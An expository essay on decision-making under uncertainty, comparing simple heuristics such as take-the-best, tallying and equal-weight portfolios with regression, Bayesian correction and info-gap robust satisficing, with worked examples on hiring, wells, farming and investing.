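Variance also shrinks as data accumulate, so the method that predicts best can change with the amount of data. Parpart and colleagues showed this with one of the original data sets, which has 22 houses (231 pairs) and ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms and the current taxes. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits. Take-the-best predicted prices better than regression when the methods learned from 20 pairs, but regression did better when they learned from 100.

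### Which environments favour which rule

According to early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that Gigerenzer and Brighton summarize, tallying does well under three conditions: the outcome is hard to predict, so that even the best weighted sum explains no more than half of its variance; there are at most ten past cases per cue; and the cues are correlated. All three make it difficult to estimate weights accurately. Correlation does so because it is hard to separate the effects of two cues that usually agree, but it also means that dividing the weight wrongly between them does less harm to the predictions. A firm with three cues and 30 past employees has only ten cases per cue, so it should consider tallying.

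For take-the-best, the best-known results concern how quickly the cues decline in importance. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Laura Martignon proved that the rule is optimal if the cues are independent once we know which option is better, and if each cue can outvote all the cues ranked below it. To check the second condition, convert each validity v into odds, v/(1 − v). It holds if

odds of each cue > product of the odds of all the cues below it

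With validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the odds are 9, 2.33 and 1.5. The top cue passes because 9 is greater than 2.33 × 1.5, or 3.5, and the second passes because 2.33 is greater than 1.5. The hiring firm's cues fail because references have odds of 4, which is less than the product of the odds for experience and the lack of a degree, 3 × 2, or 6. If these figures were accurate and the cues independent in this sense, the odds would be 6 to 4 that Anna is the better applicant, and take-the-best would be wrong to pick Ben.

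But five pairs are far too few to establish such figures. The theorem gives the conditions under which take-the-best would be the right rule for someone who knew the true validities. The binary environment shows that this is different from predicting well after learning the ranking from a small sample. A third result, which does concern prediction, is that when cues are highly correlated and mostly repeat each other, take-the-best matches or beats a more cautious rule that keeps checking cues until two agree.

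That cautious rule, which stops once two cues favour the same option, works well when the chooser knows little about which cues are best and can easily look them up, because it depends much less on the ranking. In choosing between Anna and Ben, someone using it would check references, then experience, and find that they favour different candidates. The missing degree would then decide the choice in Anna's favour.

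### Heuristics as extreme priors

If the problem with regression is that it relies too heavily on a small sample, the chooser could keep all the information and rely on it less, rather than discard some of it. Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best are both extreme cases of this approach.

They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimize

sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights

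When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Increasing θ pulls the weights towards zero. Bayes' rule gives the same estimates if the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η², and θ equals the error variance divided by η². For a given error variance, a larger θ therefore corresponds to a narrower prior.

To derive tallying, suppose the direction of each cue is already known: more experience never hurts, for example. The prior for each weight is then only the positive half of the bell curve. Now make the prior narrower and narrower. The data have less and less influence, and the estimate of each weight approaches the average of its prior, which is

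η × √(2/π), or about 0.8 × η

This shrinks to zero, but it is the same for every cue. Multiplying all the weights by the same number never changes which option has the higher total, so in the limit the options are compared with equal weights, which is tallying.

Take-the-best needs a different prior, because it ignores the overlap between cues but not their validities. A regression on a single cue, with no others present, gives that cue a weight of

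2 × validity − 1

For the hiring firm, these weights are 0.5 for experience, 0.6 for references and −0.33 for the degree. Parpart and colleagues' model makes one prediction per cue. Each prediction can also use the other cues, and the prior penalizes only that use. Every prediction matches ordinary regression's when there is no penalty, and uses only its own cue when the penalty is infinite.

For Anna and Ben, the infinite penalty gives predictions of 0.5 from experience, −0.6 from references and 0.33 from the degree. The prediction from references is the largest in absolute value, and it is negative, so following it gives Ben the job, as take-the-best does. Two of the three predictions are positive, so counting signs favors Anna, as tallying does.

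A continuous range of methods between the two ends takes some account of overlap, or of differences in weight. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range on the same 20 data sets, with training sets of 10, 20 and 115 pairs where the data allowed. With 10 or 20 pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 data sets and tallying beat it on 11, so the less-is-more effect was real. But a prior of intermediate strength did better than either end. They report this for all 20 data sets, although in their appendix they say only that performance "usually" peaked in the middle for the model based on take-the-best.

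Tallying's advantage over regression disappeared when both methods were given the direction of every cue in advance. Regression then predicted better, even with ten pairs. Much of the apparent benefit of equal weights must therefore have come from regression getting the directions wrong in small samples.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best choice. A heuristic can beat a method that uses the data badly, as ordinary regression does by putting no prior on the weights, but some method with a suitable prior will do at least as well as the heuristic. Using all the information had some benefit even on the data sets that researchers had used to argue for less-is-more effects.

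How much a real forecaster could gain is less clear. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 prior strengths on each data set and looked at which predicted best. This shows that a better setting existed, but not that someone with ten past cases could have found it, and a badly chosen strength could do worse than the heuristic. It helps that the best strength stayed roughly the same as the training set grew, but it can differ between domains. Tallying with known directions doesn't require choosing a prior strength.

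The two camps largely agree on the mechanism. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves mention ridge regression as a method that adds some bias but reduces variance by more. A follow-up paper, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022), combines the approaches by using tallying to build a prior for regression. The estimates can start from tallying's equal weights and move away from them as evidence comes in.

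### The reply from ecological rationality

Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, briefly object that Parpart and colleagues' proof covers only a few basic heuristics in simple problems and assumes that the possible states and outcomes are known. They see ecological rationality as being about decisions where nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. In such decisions, an optimal solution is not well defined, and probabilities may be meaningless.

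This objection doesn't affect the proof or the results on the 20 data sets. Those were prediction problems with fixed cues and two possible answers, and researchers who favor heuristics had chosen them as evidence. The objection does limit how widely the conclusion applies, because "use the right prior" is little help to someone who can't say what the prior should be about. But Fu and Sridharan would also need evidence that heuristics do better in such open-ended situations, and a comparison on a fixed data set can't provide it.

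Some researchers in this tradition are now trying to build heuristics into AI systems. Gigerenzer, Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek and Mohan Sridharan lead a group at Bielefeld University that held workshops on the subject in December 2025 and summer 2026. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, notes that heuristics resemble a family of machine-learning models that engineers optimize to use few inputs. Testing the two against each other would be informative because both leave out most of the information, but optimization determines what is left out only in the machine-learning models.

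Fu and Sridharan's own, broader test used a system that helps people in a simulated home and must interpret ambiguous requests, such as "place a fruit on the table" when there are apples, oranges and bananas. The system scores each object on how well it fits the words, how prominent it has been in the session and whether the user tends to prefer it. If the scores don't single out one object, it asks the user. The system consistently outperformed baselines built on large language models. However, it also includes a logical reasoner, a store of facts about objects and a record of each user's habits, so the result can't be credited to simple heuristics alone.

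## Does a maximizer that models its own errors win back the lead?

In the example with options A and B, the simple rule earned 0.357 and the noise-aware maximizer earned 0.399. The rule already made the best use of A's measurement alone, so the difference of 0.042 is the value of B's noisy measurement. A theorem guarantees that free information never has a negative expected value for a chooser who applies Bayes' rule correctly.

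### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967 to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book extended expected utility theory to subjective probabilities.

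Suppose the hiring firm's corrected estimates are 61.2 for Anna and 56.2 for Ben, and it can phone Ben's former boss for free. It expects the call to move Ben's estimate to either 66.2 or 46.2, with equal probability. These must average 56.2, or the firm's present estimate would be wrong. If the firm calls, it hires Ben at 66.2 half the time and Anna at 61.2 the other half, so it expects 63.7, compared with 61.2 if it hires Anna without calling. If the call could only move Ben's estimate by 3 points, the firm would hire Anna either way, so calling would neither raise nor lower the expected result.

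Good's proof generalizes this. A chooser who looks first can pick the best option for each possible result, while one who doesn't look has to pick the same option for all of them. Therefore

average over results of (value of the best option given that result) ≥ value of the best single option on average

The two sides are equal only if one option is at least as good as the others whatever the result. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes Savage's shorter argument that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

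Good applied the theorem to evidence the chooser already has by treating the act of reading it as an observation. A firm with references on file should read them, provided that reading and using them takes almost no time or money. An ideal Bayesian therefore cannot show less-is-more effects of the kind Gigerenzer and Brighton describe.

According to Wheeler, the theorem assumes that the chooser will update by Bayes' rule, keep the same preferences, and pick the option with the highest expected value after looking. It also assumes that nobody else will react to the chooser's being informed. If buyers know that a used-car dealer can tell good cars from bad, for example, they may refuse to buy at all, so the dealer might do better not knowing. The theorem can also fail for a chooser who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

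Most importantly, the theorem is about expected value calculated from the chooser's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, free information can make the actual result worse.

### Misjudging the noise

The true values of A and B have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in their measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 2. Suppose a maximizer has everything right except B's noise, which it takes to be s. It multiplies A's measurement by 0.8, as before, and B's by

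b = 1/(1 + s²)

The correct s of 2 gives a b of 0.2. The gap between the two corrected estimates has a variance of 0.8² × 1.25 + b² × 5, or 0.8 + 5b². A's true value accounts for 0.8 of this and B's for b, so the same steps as for the naive maximizer give

earnings = 0.399 × (0.8 + b) / √(0.8 + 5b²)

What the maximizer expects to earn is different, because it calculates with the wrong noise level:

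| Noise the maximizer assumes for B | What it expects to earn | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.319 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.362 |
| 1.5 | 0.420 | 0.392 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.379 |

In the top row, the maximizer calculates that looking at B's measurement will raise its earnings from 0.357 to 0.505, but it earns only 0.319, less than if it hadn't looked. A maximizer that assumes half the true noise still earns 0.362, slightly more than the simple rule's 0.357. Setting the formula equal to 0.357 gives a b of 0.533, which corresponds to an assumed noise of about 0.94. The maximizer therefore falls behind the rule only when it underestimates the variance of B's error by a factor of more than four.

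For someone who doesn't know how unreliable a source is, overestimating the noise is safer here than underestimating it. As s grows, b falls towards zero and the maximizer turns into the simple rule, so its earnings approach 0.357 from above.

Errors in the two noise estimates can also compound, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice. A maximizer that estimates B's noise at 1, half the true value, and A's noise at 1, double the true value, weights both measurements equally. It then makes the same choices as the naive maximizer and earns 0.319, less than the rule.

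### Being unsure about the noise

A Bayesian can treat the noise level as another unknown and use the measurement as evidence about it. Suppose B's noise is either 0.5 or 4, with equal probability. The corrected estimate is then 0.59 for a measurement of 1 and 0.79 for a measurement of 2, but only 0.26 for a measurement of 4. A measurement of 4 would be very unlikely if the noise were 0.5, so the noise is almost certainly 4 and the measurement is nearly worthless. Good's theorem still applies if the probabilities for the two noise levels are right, so the chooser can't gain by ignoring B.

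In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that an agent unsure of its own precision should stop after a few good cues, even if gathering more took no effort and computation were unlimited. Bogdan presents this as resolving the dispute between Bayesians and defenders of heuristics.

The agent in this model doesn't maximize expected value. It minimizes "expected free energy", a score from active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In Bogdan's version, one more cue improves the score only if

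information about the answer > information about the agent's own precision

The first kind of information declines as cues accumulate, until the second kind outweighs it and the agent stops. In a simulation with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to 5 as uncertainty about precision increased.

The weak point is the right-hand side, which penalizes learning about one's own reliability. In the example with two noise levels, this learning stopped the maximizer from trusting a reading of 4. An agent that wants to choose well has no reason to avoid it. Bogdan acknowledges that replacing free energy with expected utility "would dissolve" the result. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with this particular objective stops early, but not whether stopping early earns more.

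Bogdan also proves that the agent makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best when each cue can outvote all the cues below it together, a condition that Katsikopoulos and Martignon found. A Bayesian who used every cue would make the same choices under that condition. Bogdan points out that the condition does not involve uncertainty about precision. In a simpler version of the model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was strictly best in only 40 of 1,875 parameter settings.

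An experiment in the paper tested whether longer reasoning reduces the accuracy of seven language models when a question has no settled answer. On 31 questions, the correct response was "cannot be determined". The models chose it 77 percent of the time when told to answer directly and 62 to 67 percent of the time when told to reason first. On 14 control questions with definite answers, accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

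Most of the effect came from three models of the Qwen family. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same tendency, but neither result was conclusive on its own. Reasoning helped the smallest model, Phi-3.5. Bogdan did not test models that specialize in long reasoning. The scoring is a bigger problem because it gave no credit to a model that reasoned its way to a sensible best guess. The experiment measures how readily models decline to answer, which differs from how well they combine cues of uncertain reliability.

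### Small and large worlds

The examples with A and B take place in what Savage called a small world. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. "Look before you leap" describes a chooser who plans for every contingency in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" describes one who doesn't. Savage's theory is for the first kind of chooser, but he thought no human could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way.

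*Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts two engineering problems. A manufacturer that wants to make a can from as little tin as possible can find a design and prove that no other uses less. An aircraft maker designing a flight control system can't list all the conditions it will meet, so there may be no optimal design.

A world can also be too large because it requires too much computation, as in chess. Wheeler quotes Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected that trying would lead to paradox.

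Even in a small world, Savage's axioms only require a person's decisions to be consistent with one another. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and can satisfy every axiom while holding probabilities far from the true ones. Savage expected people to improve their first guesses by imagining every piece of information they might receive, working out what they would then believe, and revising their guesses until all these beliefs were consistent. This isn't possible in a large world, where some things happen that they didn't imagine. Binmore's main example of this is the credit crunch of 2007–2008.

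Binmore doesn't object to a prior that has worked well in similar cases. Meta's repeated experiments and the thousands of headline tests at Upworthy come close to meeting that condition, because someone can check the assumed noise and prior against results. Investing is harder because the data are very noisy and markets change, even though the options are easy to list and the records go back decades.

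### Equal weights in the stock market

The standard theory of portfolio choice, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, tells an investor how to divide money among N assets. It needs the average return of each asset above that of a safe investment (μ), and a table of how much the returns vary and move together (Σ). The best weights are

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹ μ

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 averages and 325 variances and covariances. The equal-weight rule puts 1/N of the money into each asset and estimates nothing.

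In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal weights with 14 models on seven data sets. The models included Markowitz's formula, which ignores estimation error, and extensions designed to reduce its effect. None was consistently better than equal weights on measures that included the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation). Using figures typical of the American stock market, they estimated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

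Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain where such a number comes from. If an investor puts estimates from T months straight into Markowitz's formula, then for large N and T the portfolio achieves roughly this share of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + (N/T)/SR²)]

SR is the best possible monthly ratio, which Yuan and Zhou set at 0.144, close to that of the S&P 500 index. With 25 assets and ten years of data, the formula gives 27 percent of SR. They suppose that equal weights achieve 85 percent, which the investor needs 3,205 months of data to match. If equal weights achieved only 60 percent, the investor would need about 714 months. The famous figure depends heavily on equal weights being close to the best portfolio.

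Yuan and Zhou prove that if a single common factor explains the average returns of all assets, and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, the equal-weight portfolio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows. In such a market, the equal-weight rule has little bias and no estimation variance. Real markets meet these conditions only partly. Equal-weight portfolios of randomly selected S&P 500 stocks did almost as well as the index but fell short of the best portfolio chosen in hindsight.

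An investor can also use equal weights as the target for shrinkage. In *Markowitz meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011), the investor puts a share d of the money into an estimated portfolio and the rest into equal weights. When the estimated portfolio is an unbiased version of Markowitz's, the expected loss compared with the ideal portfolio is proportional to

(1 − d)² × loss from the bias of equal weights + d² × loss from the variance of the estimates

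The best d is the bias loss divided by the sum of the two losses. If the two losses are equal, d is one half, and the mixture loses half as much as either portfolio alone. The investor has to estimate d, so a real mixture can still do worse than equal weights, but one number is much easier to estimate than 350.

Tu and Zhou simulated a market with 25 assets, gave each method 120 months of data, and measured its return after a deduction for risk. Equal weights scored 3.85 percent.

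| Method | On its own | Mixed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09% | 3.84% |
| Jorion | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61% | 5.09% |

Jorion's method already corrects for noise through shrinkage, but on its own it lost money after the deduction for risk. Mixed with equal weights, it did better than anything else in the table. With ten years of data, the correction also needed a good starting point, which in this case was the equal-weight heuristic. Parpart and colleagues found something similar in judgments from cues, where priors between regression and the heuristics usually predicted best.

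Yuan and Zhou find that mixing estimated portfolios with equal weights helps when there are few assets relative to months of data, but not when there are many. With many assets, improving on equal weights requires new information, such as known patterns of mispricing or machine-learning forecasts. Using this information improved results substantially in past data, but Yuan and Zhou warn that it may stop working.

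For *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024), Gelmini and Uberti repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023, including the financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no strategy beat equal weights on every data set, although more of them won on some. Results for the same method varied enormously. Bayes-Stein, a shrinkage method, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.07 on a set of industry portfolios, where equal weights had 0.22. On a set of 24 portfolios, most of them sorted by company size and value, it had 0.46 against 0.19. (On that second set it was behind on another measure, the sure return that an investor would accept instead.)

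The industry portfolios also show how much estimation error hurts performance. Markowitz's formula would have achieved a ratio of 0.55 with hindsight, but it achieved 0.06 using only the previous 120 months. Gelmini and Uberti then gave the methods all the past data available at each point, and still none of them won systematically. Old data may be part of the problem, since markets can change over decades.

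In the main comparison, the strategy that beat equal weights most often gives every asset the same share of the portfolio's total risk. Its Sharpe ratio was significantly higher on three of the six data sets, though lower on a fourth. It estimates variances and covariances but ignores average returns, which are notoriously hard to estimate.

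## What does robust satisficing offer when the size of the error is unknown?

A noise-aware maximizer needs to know how noisy its estimates are, and a large enough mistake about this can make it do worse than a simple rule. Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory for choosers who have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it could be. His *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) presents it as an alternative to Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which requires probabilities that the chooser may be unable to get.

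Suppose a village can drill one well. A survey suggests that a site on the hill would yield 10 litres a minute and a site in the valley 8. The rock on the hill is more irregular, so the surveyor expects errors there to be four times as large, but can't say how large errors usually are at either site. The hill therefore gets an error scale of 4 and the valley 1, where only the ratio is meaningful.

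Around each estimate, Ben-Haim draws a series of nested sets, one for every size of error h. At size h, the true yield can be anywhere within 4h of 10 on the hill, and anywhere within h of 8 in the valley. There is no largest h, and no h has a probability. The village then states what it requires, say 6 litres a minute. The robustness of a site is the largest h at which even the lowest yield in the set meets the requirement. That lowest yield is the estimate minus h times the error scale. Setting it equal to the requirement and solving for h gives

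robustness = (estimate − requirement) / error scale

or zero if this is negative.

The hill scores (10 − 6)/4 = 1 and the valley scores (8 − 6)/1 = 2, so the village should drill in the valley. Robust satisficing means choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still meet a required outcome. If the village needs 9 litres instead, the hill scores 0.25 and the valley zero, so it should drill on the hill. The preference switches at a requirement of about 7.33 litres, where both sites score two thirds. A naive maximizer would drill on the hill whatever the village needed.

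An option always has zero robustness when it must deliver its full estimated value. If the village needs all of the 10 litres that the survey estimates for the hill, even the smallest overestimate will leave it short.

### Maximizing the chance of success

Robustness involves no probabilities, but it can rank options in the same order as probabilities would. Suppose the true yields follow bell curves centred on the estimates, with a standard deviation of 4c on the hill and c in the valley, where nobody knows c. For any requirement up to the estimate,

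chance of meeting the requirement = Φ(robustness / c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ always rises with z, so the more robust site also has the better chance of success, whatever c is. If c is 1, the figures are:

| Litres required | Robustness, hill | Robustness, valley | Chance, hill | Chance, valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
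| 6 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | 77% | 84% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 60% | 16% |

If c were 2, the chances in the top row would fall to 69 and 84 percent, but the valley would still be ahead.

The ranking does not separate the sites when the requirement is very ambitious. If the village needs 12 litres, both sites score zero, although the hill has a 31 percent chance of supplying that much and the valley almost none. Ben-Haim has a second measure for such cases, opportuneness, which is the smallest error that could raise an option to the desired level. Smaller values are better, and opportuneness is 0.5 for the hill and 4 for the valley.

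Ben-Haim proves that robustness and probability match even without a bell curve, as long as the errors have the same distribution at every option once each is divided by its error scale. The chooser then doesn't need to know that distribution or c, but still has to get the error scales right. A surveyor who mixed up the two scales would give the hill a robustness of 4 and the valley 0.5. The village would then choose the hill, with an 84 percent chance of getting its 6 litres, over the valley, with a 98 percent chance.

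The true values also have to be centred on the estimates, and because of the optimizer's curse they often aren't. Suppose wells in the district average 6 litres with a standard deviation of 2, and the survey errors have a standard deviation of 4 on the hill and 1 in the valley. Shrinkage lowers the hill's estimate to 6.8 and the valley's to 7.6, with remaining standard deviations of about 1.8 and 0.9. If the village needs 8 litres, the raw estimates give the hill a robustness of 0.5 and the valley 0, but the chance of success is 25 percent on the hill and 33 percent in the valley. The village could calculate robustness from the corrected estimates instead, but to correct them it has to know the size of the error, which info-gap theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

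When the conditions do hold, and at least one estimate exceeds the requirement, a robust satisficer chooses like an expected-utility maximizer that assigns 1 to every outcome that meets the requirement and 0 to every other. It is therefore still an explicit maximizer, but of the probability of meeting the requirement. If the requirement stays fixed, its choices also fit the definition of a coherent maximizer. However, it places no value on exceeding the requirement. A village that can sell its surplus water may prefer the hill even if it needs only 6 litres, because the expected yield there is 2 litres higher.

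### Should it replace expected utility?

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that robust satisficing is the right standard of rational choice when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. Unlike Simon, they think even a chooser with unlimited computing power should satisfice in such cases, because the probabilities needed for the calculation are missing.

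Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing between half a dozen colleges. The standard advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and pick the highest total. But the scores may be wrong, and so may the weights, since a seventeen-year-old who loves field biology may lose interest in it. Nobody can predict whether the student will get along with a roommate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the student decide what counts as a good enough experience and pick the college that would still provide it if the estimates were badly wrong. They write that the student is "still trying to maximize something", namely confidence in a good enough outcome.

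Someone saving for retirement could ask which investments would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions. Those investments may be very different from the portfolio with the highest estimated return.

They also see a use for robust satisficing when probabilities are available. For example, several excellent colleges may be so close in expected quality that nobody can tell which is best, yet differ greatly in how good they would be if things went wrong. A maximizer whose utility function covered those bad outcomes would also consider that difference, so the example supports thinking about robustness more than it supports adopting a new standard.

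An obvious objection is that robustness matters only because large errors are less probable than small ones. Schwartz and colleagues reply by comparing two colleges. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, a student at Brown still has someone to turn to if one of Brown's biologists leaves. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. *Tough enough?*, a 2022 paper in the philosophy journal Synthese, takes up the same objection for Robust Decision-Making, a related method for long-term policy that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. It asks whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities.

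The college example suggests that they do. Three biologists are safer than one if they are all about equally likely to leave. If Brown's three were about to retire and Swarthmore's had just been hired, counting them would mislead the student, who could discover this only by judging how likely they were to leave. The error scales in the well example are also a judgement about probability, because they compare the size of the errors at the two sites.

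### Sniedovich's objections

The most persistent critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, shows that info-gap theory is a case of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed decades earlier. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. For example, it ranks an envelope containing $201 or $202 above one that could contain $500 million but might contain only $2.

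Info-gap becomes a maximin problem if the chooser picks both an option and an error size h, and an opponent then picks the worst true value in the set of that size. The chooser scores h if the outcome still meets the requirement and zero otherwise. The chooser does best by picking the most robust option and setting h to its robustness.

One of Sniedovich's online reviews, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), quotes Ben-Haim's reply that a robust satisficer can choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". In the wells example, a village using maximin has to decide how large an error to guard against. At an h of 0.5, the worst yields are 8 litres on the hill and 7.5 in the valley, so it drills on the hill. At an h of 1, they are 6 and 7, so it drills in the valley. A village using robust satisficing only has to specify how much water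 it needs.

With continuous errors like these, the most robust option is still always a maximin choice when h equals that option's robustness, because at that h the worst outcome of every other option is at or below the requirement. A village that knows its needs better than its surveyor's accuracy will find info-gap easier to use, but any site it chooses this way is also a maximin choice for some h.

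Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Robustness depends only on what happens near the estimate, up to the smallest error that causes a failure, and Sniedovich proves that extending the range of possible values beyond that point doesn't change the result. Yet Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess.

Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who divides a budget between two assets with equal error scales and needs a value of 10. If the estimates are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60 percent into the first asset and has a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, it divides the money equally and has a robustness of 14.1. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the share in the first asset rises from 0 to 100 percent. An investor who guesses the estimates is therefore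 also guessing the portfolio, and can't tell this from the robustness score.

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that the same measure has existed since the 1960s as the "radius of stability", which engineers use for disturbances around a known state. A plan can be robust near the estimate but fragile elsewhere. Suppose one plan works for every error up to 2 and for none beyond, while another fails only for errors between 1 and 1.1. The first is twice as robust by this measure, but the second is much better if errors are usually around 10. This can't happen with the wells, because a site that fails at one yield also fails at every lower one. Ben-Haim's theorem about probability likewise assumes that performance moves in one direction as the uncertain quantity increases.

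The conservation scientist Mark Burgman, who has recommended info-gap for planning nature reserves, replied that Sniedovich's idea of severe uncertainty is "too narrow to be useful". Sniedovich answered that the idea is Ben-Haim's own (*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, 2009). Sniedovich accepts that solid data or experience can justify relying on an estimate, but says that the uncertainty is then not severe. Info-gap therefore can't make up for an estimate that is a wild guess, and is most useful to someone who has informative estimates and knows which ones are less reliable, but not how large the errors are overall.

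### Where the requirement comes from

Some requirements come from outside, such as the amount of water a village needs. For a business, Schwartz and colleagues suggest requiring a return that compares favourably with its competitors'. A chooser can also calculate robustness for a range of requirements and decide how much to give up for more robustness. Each litre the village does without adds 0.25 to the robustness of the hill and 1 to that of the valley.

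In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, Langendorf and Burgess (2025) derive an aspiration level for someone who has limited time to search for a good strategy. At each step, the searcher either stays with the current reward or tries something new. They prove that the best aspiration level is finite but higher than the average available reward. A searcher who is getting exactly the average loses nothing on average by trying again, and can keep the new strategy if it is better. But one who is never satisfied keeps drawing new strategies and earns only the average. The result also holds when searching carries a penalty, unless the penalty is so large that searching isn't worthwhile.

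An option chosen because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold will tend to be worse than estimated. Marks (2013) calls this the satisficer's curse and considers it more general than the optimizer's curse, since it can arise without any comparison between options.

Suppose the hiring firm takes the first applicant who scores at least 60. True ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the test has a typical error of 10. The firm's hires will average 68.3 on the test but only 59.2 in true ability. The curse requires noise in the measurement, so it doesn't affect Simon's house seller, for whom an offer of $15,000 is worth $15,000.

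A noise-aware satisficer would raise the pass mark to 70, the score at which the corrected estimate reaches 60. The firm would get the same mark by requiring a robustness of at least 1, with the typical error as the error scale, but this agreement is a coincidence. If the typical error were 15, the robustness requirement would give a mark of 75 and Bayes' rule would give 82.5. If it were 5, the marks would be 65 and 62.5. The robustness margin grows in proportion to the error, while the Bayesian margin grows with its square, so a firm that relied on robustness would be too lenient towards the least reliable scores.

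### Targets in optimization

Operations researchers have built a different version of robust satisficing for problems where the uncertain quantity is a probability distribution. They had usually picked a radius around the distribution seen in the data and optimized for the worst distribution within it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) notes that this radius is hard to choose or interpret. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2023) replaces the radius with a target.

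*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) expresses the idea as a score called fragility. For rewards, it is the largest value, over all other distributions, of

(target − average reward under that distribution) / distance from the reference distribution

The chooser picks the option with the lowest fragility. An option that misses the target even under the reference distribution has infinite fragility.

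Suppose a farm can grow maize, which yields 48 tonnes in a wet year and 16 in a dry one, or sorghum, which yields 36 and 28. Past records suggest that 75 percent of years are wet, so maize averages 40 tonnes and sorghum 34. The farm's target is an average of 33 tonnes. Maize would rank higher under info-gap, because the share of wet years could fall by 22 percentage points before its average missed the target, compared with 12.5 points for sorghum. Sorghum ranks higher on fragility, where a lower score is better. The worst case for both crops is that every year is dry, which lowers the probability of a wet year by 0.75. Maize would then miss the target by 17 tonnes and sorghum by 5, and dividing these shortfalls by 0.75 gives fragilities of 22.7 and 6.7.

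Info-gap ignores everything beyond the first failure, whereas fragility limits how quickly the shortfall can grow at any distance from the reference distribution. Fragility therefore avoids the part of Sniedovich's objection that concerns looking only near the estimate, but it still measures distance from a reference distribution, so a poor reference remains a problem.

Several recent methods apply the same approach to other kinds of error. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the chooser relies on a single prediction, and fragility is the most the actual result can miss the target per unit of prediction error. With a fragility of 2, a prediction that is off by 3 can cause a miss of at most 6. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) deals with products whose settings engineers can control during design but not after deployment. It searches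 for the setting that can drift furthest in any direction while performance stays above a threshold, which may not be the setting with the highest performance.

Targets can also change what a learner tries to achieve over many choices. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2025) studies repeated choices between options with unknown average rewards. It counts only the amount by which the chosen option's average falls below a threshold, so a learner is not penalized for choosing an option that meets the threshold when a better one exists.

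Unlike info-gap, the fragility approach can pick an option that worst-case optimization would never pick. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs an example with three options. Worst-case optimization picks the first for error sizes up to 1 and the second for larger ones, but the fragility approach picks the third. In another example, the target is to keep (x − 1)² at or below 1/4. Every x from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as equally good, although some of these values are not worst-case optimal. The farm would have a similar problem with a target of 15 tonnes. Both crops would always meet it, so the target would give no reason to choose between them.

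## When does it pay to ignore signals or plan fewer steps ahead?

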